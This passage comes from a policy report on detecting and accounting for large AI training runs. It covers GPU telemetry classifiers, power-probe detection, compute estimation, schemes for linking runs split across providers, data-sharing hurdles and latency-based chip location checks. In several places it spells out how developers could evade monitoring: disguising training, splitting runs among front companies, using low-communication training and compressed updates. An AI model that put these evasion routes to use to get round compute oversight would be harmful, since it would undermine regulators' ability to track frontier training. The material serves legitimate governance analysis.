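- how much memory is in use
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the cores and of the memory
- the data sent to and received from the rest of the server

They read each counter once a second, which does not measurably slow the job. The counters contain none of the customer's code, data or weights.

The researchers ran 162 workloads a total of 1,404 times, using about 117 GPU-hours. (The paper's breakdowns of the workloads add up to 149 and 152, not 162, but its run counts match the total.) Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, including scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle GPUs. Almost half of the training runs were disguised. The runs used nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200.

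Their software cut each recording into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 features from each, such as the average power, how much it varied and whether it rose and fell at regular intervals. The classifier was a random forest of 400 decision trees that vote on the answer. For practical use, they propose two forests. The first uses every feature to decide whether a job is AI. The second decides whether an AI job is training, mainly from the shape and rhythm of the readings. It ignores absolute levels of power and memory use, which depend too much on the particular chip and model.

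Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on four-fifths of the runs and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every run had been tested. They kept all the windows from each run in the same group, so the classifier could not score well just by recognising a run from its training data.

| Measure | Result | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.2% | Share of all windows with the right label |
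| Recall | 98.9% | Share of training windows that the classifier labelled as training |
| False-positive rate | 3.06% | Share of other windows that it wrongly labelled as training |
| Precision | 97.4% | Share of windows labelled as training that really were |

Five-second windows gave almost the same accuracy, 98.15 per cent. The paper describes these results as a baseline without disguises, but they come from 1,396 runs, a total that is only possible if disguised runs are included. On the hardest disguised jobs, accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent.

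A provider will often have to classify programs that were not in its classifier's training data. Rahman and Tajdari simulated this by leaving out one ordinary workload at a time, and the classifier averaged 97.6 per cent accuracy on the omitted workload. They also left out each of nine GPU models in turn, and the classifier was at least 99.4 per cent accurate on the omitted model, even when it was a consumer chip. The GPU test may be easier than it seems, because the training data could have included the same programs running on other hardware.

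Results were much weaker when the examples came from a single GPU model. A classifier trained on one data-centre chip was still more than 90 per cent accurate on another, but accuracy dropped when classifiers were moved between consumer and data-centre chips, or from one consumer chip to another. Classifiers trained only on a consumer chip were often less than 50 per cent accurate on data-centre chips. This matters little to a cloud provider, because it can collect examples on the chips it rents out.

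The small size of the jobs is a more serious limitation. Every test ran on a single server with at most eight GPUs, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. A frontier run uses thousands of such servers, and the tests did not cover the network that connects them. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to be easier to recognise because they need so much communication, and within a single server, jobs on several GPUs were easier to classify than jobs on one. But the nine counters from a GPU in a cluster of 100,000 may differ from those in the tests, especially if the operator smooths out power use.

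The mix of jobs also differs from that of a real cloud. The researchers say a notable gap is inference for many users at once, which is the kind of large job a provider would most often need to distinguish from training. Reinforcement learning is not among the categories they list for ordinary training runs. They tested only Nvidia hardware, although Google and Amazon rent out a great deal of other hardware, such as TPUs and Trainium chips.

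### Earlier and narrower results

The most widely cited earlier result concerns a different problem, identifying which type of neural network a job used. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, published recordings of 3,430 jobs on a university supercomputer with Nvidia V100 GPUs and invited others to match each job to one of 26 types. Their own best method was right 93 per cent of the time. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, raised this to just over 95 per cent by summarising the whole of each job instead of a short excerpt.

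Heim and colleagues cite the 95 per cent as evidence that workload classification is feasible. It shows that GPU measurements carry a lot of information, but Tang and colleagues describe all the labelled jobs as AI training, so the result can't show how well anyone can separate training from inference or other work. Weiss and colleagues also divided 19,481 recordings of individual GPUs, rather than the 3,430 jobs, between training and test data. Recordings from the same job could therefore appear in both sets, which would make the test too easy.

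*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) addresses another related problem, how to check whether a model in use is as large as somebody claims. One use listed on the project's code page (sept-usc, *Wave*) is enforcing a minimum model size in cloud inference, where a customer might pay for a large model and get a smaller one. The method reads detailed counters through Nsight Compute, an Nvidia tool for diagnosing slow programs.

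Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave identifies inference workloads with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy but adds 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time, so a one-minute calculation would take 13 to 54 minutes. That may be acceptable for an occasional spot check on a few responses, but nobody could monitor a 90-day training run that way. Wave's accuracy is not comparable with the 98.2 per cent figure because the two systems classify different things.

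### False alarms among 10,000 jobs

Whether an accuracy of 98.2 per cent is high enough to act on depends on how rare training is among the jobs. The figures for precision and false positives imply that slightly more than half of the windows in the test were training. In a public cloud, where most jobs are small and ordinary, the share of large training runs would be tiny.

Suppose a provider has 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are training runs. A classifier with a recall of 98.9 per cent and a false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent would usually catch all 10, but it would also flag about 306 of the other jobs. Only about 3 per cent of its alarms would be right. A provider that reported every alarm to a regulator would wrongly report about 30 customers for each genuine case.

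The provider could first discard every job on too few chips to matter. If that leaves 20 jobs, including all 10 training runs, the expected number of false alarms falls to 10 × 0.0306, or about 0.3, and about 97 per cent of alarms are right. The classifier is the same, so the improvement comes entirely from the size filter.

| Jobs examined | Training runs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
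|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 9.9 | 306 | 3% |
| The 20 largest | 9.9 | 0.3 | 97% |
| The 20 largest, if 30% of the other jobs cause false alarms | 9.9 | 3 | 77% |

The last row is included because the classifier may do worse on the 10 jobs left after filtering than it did in the test. Those jobs are big inference services or simulations, which resemble training more than the small databases and idle machines that the filter removes. Even if the classifier wrongly flagged three of the 10, the provider's staff would have only 13 cases to look into, and they could probably settle most of them by checking the customer's declaration and the network traffic. The filter assumes that each training run appears as one large job, which isn't true if a developer splits the run among accounts or providers.

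The example assumes one decision per job, but the error rates are for overlapping 30-second windows. A day-long job fills 2,880 such windows end to end. If the errors were random, a job that is not training would set off about 88 false alarms a day. The provider should therefore look at the share of windows labelled as training, which would be about 3 per cent for that job and 99 per cent for a real training run. In practice, the errors probably come mostly from a few kinds of job that resemble training the whole time. Watching those jobs for longer would not help, so the provider would need other evidence.

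Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high, given what could happen to a customer who was wrongly reported. That is a strong argument against automatic reports to a regulator, but a much weaker one against using a classifier to decide which of 20 customers to call. Users of the classifier can also adjust its threshold, because it gives a probability rather than a yes or no. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms than a provider trying not to annoy its customers.

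### Whether the provider can read the counters

Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud tenant controls its own programs but not the hardware, the hypervisor or the host operating system, which runs directly on the server. The assumption is true of a tenant in a virtual machine, but the provider still can't read the GPU driver's counters if the GPUs are passed through to that machine. The assumption is false when the tenant administers a bare-metal server or leases the building.

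The provider can use the classifier on its own only in a managed training service, or on bare metal where it runs the cluster software and the tenant has no administrator rights. The largest training runs mostly use other arrangements, which better fit the paper's second scenario, where a company runs its own hardware and a regulator wants to know what it is doing. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold in that scenario only if the chips have three protections: counters that the operator cannot alter, readings signed with a key in the hardware, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. They present building these protections as the next problem to solve.

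Until then, the provider depends on counters that the tenant passes on, but it can check the power reading against its own meters. Rahman and Tajdari tried this on a desktop computer, using a smart plug. In 13 ordinary workloads, power at the plug rose by 0.97 watts for every extra watt that the driver reported. Such a check would expose a tenant that reported idle GPUs during a training run, but it wouldn't verify the other eight counters.

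*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* describes a way to infer how hard a GPU is working from the timing of computations and the behaviour of its memory, without using the driver's counters. The method is meant to work even where nobody can trust the server or the chip's own reports. It could confirm that a supposedly idle cluster was busy, but would reveal less about the type of work.

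A provider could also classify jobs from their power use alone. Heim and colleagues cite studies that did this for supercomputer jobs about as accurately as the MIT work. They caution that accuracy may be lower in a commercial data centre, because researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, with standard software on a few types of hardware.

### A probe on the power cable

Much faster power measurements can replace the counters, at least on a single chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models in training and inference and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per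 cent accuracy, including for models it had not been trained on.

The optimizer update, which inference does not have, was the clearest sign of training. Memory speed limits this part of the training step, so the GPU does less arithmetic and its power draw briefly drops. In tests, disguised training ran 28 to 69 per cent slower than ordinary training, and an improved version of the classifier recognised most of it.

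Gargiulo and Kulp had regulators in mind, who would need physical access to the hardware and probably a permanent presence on site. A cloud provider already has both. It could fit a sensor to its own server without touching the tenant's software, so this method suits the virtual machines and tenant-run bare metal whose driver counters the provider cannot read. The sensor could also be slower than the one in the study, since accuracy hardly changed when the researchers kept only one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second. That is still far more than a server's management controller provides, so the provider would have to install new equipment.

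The evidence comes from one GPU and models of at most 21 billion parameters. The researchers also kept training steps short so that every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update. A step in a large run can take ten seconds or more, so a five-second recording could miss the update, and the provider would have to record for longer. Such detailed measurements would also worry tenants. Gargiulo and Kulp cite other researchers who used physical signals from chips to reconstruct a neural network's design and even the text that users had typed.

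A provider could probably identify a synchronised pre-training run by placing sensors on only a few dozen randomly chosen servers, because all the chips go through the same steps together. In a reinforcement learning run that keeps its two groups of chips apart, the sample would have to include both groups. The provider could use its switch records to find the groups, then place sensors in each.

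## Measuring the compute of a run, including one split across sites or providers

A provider that has recognised a training run can estimate how many operations the run takes. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting and describe two methods, one based on the hardware the customer rented and the other on measurements of what that hardware did. Both work best when the whole run stays on one cluster under one account, so a developer that wants to stay below a legal threshold has a reason to split the run across clusters or accounts.

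### Estimating from the hardware allocated

The first method needs the customer's bill, the chip's specifications and an assumption about utilisation, which is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves:

compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 34 per cent utilisation it completes about 336 trillion a second, or 2.6 × 10^21 in 90 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days therefore needs about 38,000 H100s.

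Heim and colleagues put the number of chips at around 60,000, with the same utilisation and duration. They don't state the peak speed, the only other quantity in the formula, but their result implies about 630 trillion operations per second, unless they added a margin or made an arithmetic error. No standard 16-bit figure for the H100 matches that. Even the slower version sold as a plug-in card has a peak of about 756 trillion, which gives 50,000 chips. The gap matters because a regulator that looked only at customers with 60,000 or more chips would overlook one that could finish the run with 38,000.

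The formula gives about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP for 758 H100s, just enough to cross the American export threshold, running for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Rounding each chip's peak up to 10^15 FLOP per second raises the result to about 2.4 × 10^24.

The number of H100s needed to finish a training run in a given time depends heavily on utilisation and on the number format, since an H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The table shows how many are needed to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

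| Utilisation | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65,000 | 32,500 |
| 34% | 38,200 | 19,100 |
| 40% | 32,500 | 16,200 |
| 50% | 26,000 | 13,000 |

A provider that has only the bill can't tell which figure in the table applies, and the highest is five times the lowest. Developers that train with 8-bit numbers usually keep some of the calculations in 16 bits, so their figures fall between the two columns. The headline 16-bit figure on Nvidia's specification sheet for the H100 is twice the one used here, because it applies only when the chip skips half the numbers in certain calculations, which large training runs rarely do.

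A law that sets its threshold in operations counts an 8-bit multiplication the same as a 16-bit one. A developer that switches from 16 bits to 8 therefore reaches the threshold in half the time on the same chips. Total processing performance, the measure used in export controls, avoids this by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation.

### Estimating from measured activity

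The second method replaces the assumed utilisation with measurements. For each accelerator, the provider multiplies the measured activity of its cores by its peak speed and the time, then adds up the results across all accelerators.

The provider has to choose the right measure of utilisation. The most common one for a GPU is the share of time in which it was running any program. A chip can score 100 per cent on that measure while working at 34 per cent of its peak speed, which would make the compute estimate about three times too high. A counter for the cores that do matrix arithmetic gives a much closer estimate. The provider can also estimate compute from the flow of data to and from the chip's memory, if it knows roughly how many operations this kind of job performs on each byte.

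On most large clusters the tenant controls the driver that reports these figures, so the provider has to estimate compute from power and network traffic. Heim and colleagues caution that power does not rise in proportion to the number of operations performed. A provider would first have to run known jobs on the same hardware and record their power draw at different speeds. Power smoothing, which Meta does by having its GPUs perform useless calculations, would make the estimate too high.

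If the developer has declared the size of its model and the amount of training data, the provider can work out how much compute the run should have taken and compare that with its own estimate. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only those count. Suppose a developer declares a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. The run should take about 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer kept 38,000 H100s busy for 90 days, it used nearly three times as much. Failed attempts and smaller experiments could explain the difference, or the declaration could be false.

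### A customer's total and a single job

Both methods give the total compute for a customer or a group of machines, but a customer can divide that compute among jobs in any way. The 38,000 H100s could carry out one run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred runs of 10^24 FLOP, or no training at all.

The total still sets a ceiling, because no job can use more compute than all the machines together. The provider has to calculate that ceiling at 100 per cent utilisation, since a skilled developer might exceed any lower figure. At full speed for 90 days, the 758 H100s would complete 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP with 16-bit numbers or 1.2 × 10^25 with 8-bit ones, so the customer can't have carried out a run of 10^26 FLOP on those chips in that time. Compute accounting is therefore a good way to rule out large runs by small customers, but it is much weaker evidence that a large customer has carried one out.

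To estimate a single job's compute, the provider has to count only the chips that worked on it and only the hours they spent on it. Switch records can show which machines worked together, as they did for Huawei Cloud's engineers. Heim and colleagues point out that even a measured figure is an upper limit on the run's compute, because some of the operations counted may have been unrelated to it.

### Runs spread over accounts, sites and providers

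Developers already spread large runs over several buildings for ordinary engineering reasons. For example, Meta trained its Muse Wonder models on the first stage of a multi-building cluster in Ohio, according to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*.

Limited power supply is pushing developers further toward splitting runs across sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates that ten gigawatts of chips could complete a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. If a developer divided that run equally among ten sites, someone examining each site separately would find a job of only 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

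Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish between distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates widely separated clusters, and decentralised training, in which many contributors pool their hardware and nobody is in charge. A developer hiding a run from regulators would need reliable hardware and want to keep the model to itself, so it would probably use distributed training.

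Splitting or altering jobs so that none appears to cross a threshold is known as compute structuring, after the practice of breaking up a large bank deposit to avoid a report. Several kinds of evidence can link the parts:

- **Network layout.** Two groups of servers under different accounts can share a job only if data can pass between them. If the provider has isolated them from each other and from the internet, they can't be working together.
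- **Traffic.** Parts that train at the same time have to exchange updates. If one part takes over from another, somebody has to move a checkpoint.
- **Timing.** Parts of one run tend to start and stop together, or one starts soon after another stops.
- **Ownership.** Know-your-customer checks may reveal that two tenants have the same parent company or the same client.

A provider has all of this information for its own sites, and Heim and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward for the provider to detect a run spread across them. If a run is split between providers, each has information only about its own part, which may not look unusual.

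Heim and colleagues argue that a well-chosen threshold would discourage developers from splitting runs among providers to stay below it. A new generation of models generally takes about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is slightly above the current generation, a developer would have to divide a next-generation run among more than ten providers to keep every part below it, and would struggle to find that many with enough chips. This argument depends on the threshold rising with the compute used for the largest models. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a run of 5 × 10^26, which is roughly Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, needs only six parts to keep each below the threshold, and a run of 1.5 × 10^26 needs two.

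### Why the rate matters as well as the total

A customer's compute total builds up slowly, and each new provider starts counting from zero. Suppose a developer rents 38,000 H100s from one provider for 30 days, then the same number from a second provider and a third, resuming training from the latest checkpoint each time. Each provider counts 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the threshold, although the whole run roughly reaches it.

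A provider can detect the developer's run much sooner from its rate of computation than from its total. From the first day, the chips perform about 1.3 × 10^19 operations per second, the rate needed to complete 10^26 operations in 90 days. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers estimate both the rate and the total. A provider that sees such a rate has grounds to ask what the customer did before it arrived and where it is going next, even if the customer leaves long before its total reaches the threshold.

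### A scheme for detecting split runs

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal. It rests on five assumptions: fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training; those providers record the main measurements for every job; they verify their customers' identities; they report large jobs to one another or to a central body; and developers want to finish a model within about 18 months. Given the last assumption, the scheme aims to make secret training take three years or more, by which time the model would be out of date, rather than to prevent it entirely.

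In the first stage, each provider classifies its own jobs. A job that the customer declares as training counts as training. For any other job, the provider calculates the total operations, the operations per second and the network speed between servers. It labels the job "training" if all three exceed their thresholds, "potentially training" if one or two do, and "non-training" if none does. Seferis and Fist suggest setting the threshold for the total at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of a legal threshold of 10^26, so that the parts of a split run still exceed it.

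The second stage brings together each customer's flagged jobs from every provider. For each period of time, it tests three combinations:

1. It adds up jobs that follow one another.
2. It adds up jobs that run side by side and exchange more than a set amount of data.
3. It adds up combinations of the two.

If the combined total reaches the legal threshold, or the combined rate is too high, the customer goes on a list for inspection.

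Seferis and Fist analyse three ways of evading the rules and argue that each fails. Dividing a run into consecutive jobs doesn't change the rate of computation, however often the developer changes provider. Parts that run side by side have to exchange data. A developer trying to disguise a job can add false activity but can't remove the arithmetic that training needs. Seferis and Fist support these claims by reasoning alone and did not test the scheme on real or simulated jobs.

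The argument about consecutive jobs is convincing, provided the central body knows that the jobs belong to the same customer, which depends on good identity checks. The second stage examines one customer at a time, so a developer that rents from each provider through a different front company will be examined as several smaller customers instead of one large one.

The rate threshold would also catch a great many customers. For a run of 10^26 FLOP to take three years, the threshold would have to be about 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second. That is the output of roughly 3,100 H100s at 34 per cent utilisation, or of about 18 racks of Nvidia's B300. Many companies that will never train a frontier model rent that amount, and large chatbot services rent far more. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms to avoid missing a dangerous run, and think the burden is modest because few companies can afford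 frontier training. That reasoning was more plausible when few companies used 3,000 top-end chips.

Their first assumption is also harder to satisfy than it looks. Fewer than ten providers may be able to host an entire frontier run, but a developer that splits its run needs only providers that can each host part of it. A tenth of the 10^26 run takes about 3,800 H100s or 22 racks of B300s. Many smaller clouds have that much hardware, and so does a developer that puts its own servers in a leased building.

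The scheme depends on the first-stage classifications, because the central body adds up only the jobs that providers have flagged. A provider that sets its thresholds too high, or that wants to protect a valuable customer, could leave part of a run out of the total. So could a company that is both the provider and the developer.

Even honest providers can undercount the compute of a reinforcement learning run, because the chips that generate attempts at tasks can be far from those that update the weights. In INTELLECT-2, which the start-up Prime Intellect trained over the internet, the machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that did the training, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). If different providers hosted the two groups of machines, the one hosting the training machines would see only a fifth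 of the run's compute, and the other could correctly report that its customer was running inference.

### Training that communicates rarely

Network traffic is useful evidence only if the parts of a run have to exchange a lot of data. In ordinary training, each copy of a model with a trillion parameters has to exchange about 2 TB of results after every step, at 2 bytes per parameter. If each step takes ten seconds, each copy exchanges about 1.6 million TB over 90 days, which would be hard to overlook.

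DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, needs far less traffic between clusters. Each cluster holds a complete copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps. It then sends the others the difference between its current weights and those it started from. The clusters average these differences, apply the result to the shared weights and begin again. Epoch AI reports that the method works with up to 500 steps between exchanges, which cuts the traffic 500-fold with only a small loss in the model's performance.

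The loss grows with the number of clusters. Splitting a run across eight clusters instead of one has the same effect as cutting its training compute by a factor of 1.5. A developer that did this would therefore need about 50% more compute to get the same model, and would have to hide the extra compute as well.

Kryś and colleagues think such methods make it much more feasible to run the parts of a split job in parallel. A provider could still monitor how much data a cluster sends and to which internet addresses, but would find the pattern harder to recognise. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run by Prime Intellect, the machines exchanged updates only every 38 minutes. A developer could also delay some exchanges by a few steps so that they came at irregular intervals.

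Seferis and Fist are more optimistic. They argue that even a thousandfold reduction in communication between the parts of a run would leave a conspicuous amount of data, and that a training run normally exchanges nothing with the outside world, so any steady exchange would be suspicious. They concede that their scheme would fail if the parts hardly had to communicate. One method that would allow this trains the separate "experts" of a mixture-of-experts model independently and combines them at the end, but nobody has shown that it works for frontier models.

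In a small experiment published in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (July 2026), Sarbakysh and Moskvin connected two servers with two Nvidia A100 GPUs each and trained a model with 8 billion parameters, first in the ordinary way and then with DiLoCo, where the servers exchanged updates every 500 steps. Total traffic between the servers fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. But each DiLoCo exchange produced a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, while a chatbot's traffic between the same servers averaged about 10 kilobytes per second, so an alarm set at 1 megabyte per second would have detected the DiLoCo run.

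The experiment is good evidence that basic DiLoCo can be detected inside a cluster whose owner says it only runs inference. It is weaker evidence that DiLoCo can be detected on links between providers, where backups, datasets and users' requests create far more background traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also did not compress the updates, and they left reinforcement learning and LoRA, which changes only a small set of added weights, for later work.

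Compression can make the updates exchanged during a training run much smaller. In *Covenant-72B*, a run over the internet, each participant sent only one in every 64 values, using 14 bits for each value and its position. It kept what it hadn't sent and added it to later updates. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that this made the updates 146 times smaller.

If a developer could combine that compression with 500 steps between exchanges, each cluster training the trillion-parameter model would upload about 27 GB every 83 minutes, or 42 TB in 90 days. That equals only three full checkpoints, and a customer that backed up a checkpoint to another region every week would send four times as much. Seferis and Fist suggest setting the data threshold for parallel jobs a few orders of magnitude below the traffic of ordinary training. A thousandfold reduction would put the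 threshold at 1,600 TB, far too high to catch this run. Nobody has shown that the combination works for such a large model, but a scheme meant to last several years shouldn't assume that it won't.

If the traffic test failed, the rate threshold would not catch a split run either. A developer could rent just under 3,100 H100s from each of nine providers and finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four months. The central body could catch such a run by adding up all of a customer's flagged jobs, whether or not they exchange data. That would put every large AI company on the inspection list, and a developer that wanted to stay off it would have to hide who owned the accounts.

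### The largest runs over the internet

As of late 2026, Covenant-72B appears to be the largest training run by compute in which separate hardware owners trained a model together over ordinary internet connections. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, and at least 70 took part overall. They alternated between training for 20 minutes and exchanging updates for an average of 70 seconds. In tests, the model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023.

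Other projects claim records by number of parameters, which is a poor measure of compute. 0G Labs (2026) cites a 107-billion-parameter model that it trained in July 2025. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes a model with 100 billion parameters, but its developers stopped training after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, or roughly 7 × 10^20 FLOP. The next model from Covenant-72B's network, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, finished training in August 2026 and is much smaller. The compute record is still uncertain, because Epoch AI's range for the largest earlier runs extends up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

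All of these runs used a tiny fraction of the compute of frontier training. Covenant-72B used about a two-hundredth of 10^26 FLOP, and a single customer with 758 H100s could have matched it in under three weeks. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in internet runs was growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training, but would still not catch up this decade. It considered frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible, with the shortage of volunteers' chips as the main obstacle.

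That obstacle would not stop a wealthy developer that rented ten clusters from ten providers. The internet runs are therefore better evidence of what the methods can do than of how large a hidden run could be. The closest small-scale example of such a run is Orion-100B, whose developers rented 48 GPUs from several providers in five American data centres and ran them as one system. They also split the model among the machines, so each GPU held only a sixteenth of it.

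*Covenant-72B* also shows why simply comparing internet addresses can fail to link the parts of a run. Each participant uploaded its updates to storage run by the internet company Cloudflare, and the others downloaded them from there, so the participants never connected to one another directly. Two cloud providers hosting parts of such a run would each record traffic to Cloudflare, as they do for many other customers. To link the parts, they would have to match the sizes and times of the transfers or obtain Cloudflare's records.

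*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become much harder to detect within a decade if these methods continue to scale. But Kryś and colleagues note that the methods change where the chips can be, not how many a run needs. Somebody still has to rent tens of thousands of accelerators, and every provider involved will have billing records.

### What providers would have to share

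To find a run split between providers, someone has to compare those bills and the related measurements. Seferis and Fist propose that providers replace customers' names with codes. The table lists what such a report would probably need to contain.

| Information | What it could reveal about a split run | Why companies might object |
|---|---|---|
| A code for the customer's ultimate owner | Accounts under different names that belong together | Others could guess who is behind it |
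| Chip type and number, start and end times | Parts that run together or follow one another | It shows when a developer is training, and so when it may release a model |
| Estimated total and rate | Whether the parts jointly cross a threshold | It shows a provider's sales and a customer's capacity |
| Size, time and destination of outside transfers | Parts that exchange updates or checkpoints | Addresses can identify people, and patterns can reveal training methods |

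The code has to be the same at every provider, or nobody can match the records. If each provider calculated it from a company registration number by a public formula, anyone could apply the formula to the few dozen companies that train large models and find out which code belonged to which company. A central body could prevent this by supplying a secret key for the calculation. The code would also have to represent the ultimate owner, since two subsidiaries of the same owner have different registration numbers.

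Privacy law is the smaller obstacle, since it covers little beyond the names of beneficial owners and staff login addresses. Heim and colleagues say that providers need a solid legal basis for using personal data for a new purpose and should explain in their terms of service which measurements they collect and why.

Transfers between countries are more legally sensitive. The European Court of Justice struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data from the EU to the United States, and Heim and colleagues expect an American reporting scheme to face similar challenges. They suggest that a provider could report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, which would then pass some of the information to the US government.

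Competition law is a harder problem, because the companies sharing the information are rivals. If Microsoft, Google and Amazon knew one another's large customers, capacity and contract dates, they could divide up the market or keep prices high. Google also trains its own models, so it would learn when a competing developer started a large run. Heim and colleagues say that sharing client data could raise antitrust problems, but they expect oversight limited to the largest jobs to have little effect on competition overall.

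Seferis and Fist suggest that providers might exchange information voluntarily before any regulator exists, which is the arrangement most likely to worry competition authorities. If a law instead required each provider to report to a public body, the providers wouldn't need to see one another's data. The body could match the reports and tell a provider only that one of its customers needed further review.

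Heim and colleagues also propose technical methods that would let providers compare records without revealing them. For example, two providers could run a protocol that shows only which customer codes appear on both their lists. This would work well for a developer that bought through the same company at both, but it would miss one that used two unrelated front companies, because the codes wouldn't match. The providers would then have to compare transfers and start times, which are much harder to keep secret while searching for a match.

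Providers in countries outside the scheme would report nothing. Seferis and Fist regard this political problem as the main difficulty, since the United States, the EU and China would all have to agree on a common procedure. If a developer placed a third of a 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP run with a provider outside the scheme, the central body would have records of only 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold.

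## Checking a provider's account from outside

A central body that adds up providers' reports needs those reports to be true and complete. Most providers have little reason to falsify them, because the figures come from their billing records. But some would lose money, or break their own country's law, by reporting a particular run accurately. A regulator that doubts a provider's report can compare it with other evidence, such as chips' response times, the site's electricity supply and customs records.

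### When a provider's word is weak evidence

A provider's account is least reliable when the provider is also the developer, as when Google, Meta or SpaceXAI trains on its own machines. The staff who would report the run are employed by the company that wants to finish it, and there is no separate customer whose invoices could contradict their report.

Some cloud providers own part of the AI developers that rent their chips. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Amazon and Google both rent chips to Anthropic and have invested in it. Amazon had committed $8 billion by the end of 2024. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. If a regulator stopped a training run at one of these developers, its provider could lose money on its investment as well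 as the rent.

A customer can also own part of its provider. OpenAI has invested in SB Energy, which is to operate OpenAI's site in Milam County. Under a 2025 supply contract, OpenAI also received $350 million of CoreWeave's shares.

A provider with no such investments may still depend on one customer. Microsoft accounted for 62 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, so CoreWeave would have risked most of its business by reporting Microsoft for an undeclared run.

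Governments may also want to keep a training run secret. China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. American providers operate classified data centres for US intelligence agencies and could not freely describe the jobs there to an international body.

These interests don't show that any provider has lied. A provider would find it easier to leave a job out of a report than to invent bills, payments and power purchases that all match, so outside checks are most useful when they can reveal chips or buildings the provider never mentioned.

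### How signal delay limits a chip's distance

One check needs only a clock and a network connection. A landmark server, whose position the verifier knows, sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or roughly 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so:

greatest possible distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond

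If a reply arrives after 5 ms, the chip is within 500 km of the landmark. It is usually much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and equipment along the way adds delay. If part of the route used radio or hollow-core fibre, where signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, the limit would be nearly 750 km. Measuring from several landmarks gives several circles, and the chip must be where they all overlap.

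The chip's owner can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light. A short delay therefore proves that a machine is near the landmark, but a long one doesn't prove that it is far away (Alpay and Alpay, 2026, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*). So to show that a chip is not in China, a verifier has to show that it is somewhere else.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 2 ms. The chip must then be within 200 km, which rules out Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, more than 1,900 km away. But the chip could be in Singapore or across the strait in Johor. The verifier would need a landmark within a few kilometres of the chip to tell which, since every 0.1 ms of delay adds 10 km to the radius.

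*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the precision of such methods at 10 to 1,000 km. It still favors them over satellite positioning, which someone can fake with about $200 of equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also describes their precision as relatively low.

How precisely delays can locate a server depends largely on how close the nearest landmark is, as Alpay and Alpay found when they tested servers they had rented. For one that was supposed to be in Sofia, Bulgaria, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and they could not rule out Reykjavik from the delays alone. For another, with an Nvidia B200, they used 169 measuring devices from RIPE Atlas, a public network. The nearest device got a reply in 0.79 ms, which put the server within 79 km of it. Together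 the devices placed the server within 44 km of its claimed site and ruled out all 11 false locations the researchers tried.

One of the 169 devices reported a time that was physically impossible for its registered position, so the researchers discarded it. A verifier has to know where its landmarks really are and who controls them, because anyone who takes over a landmark can invent its measurements.

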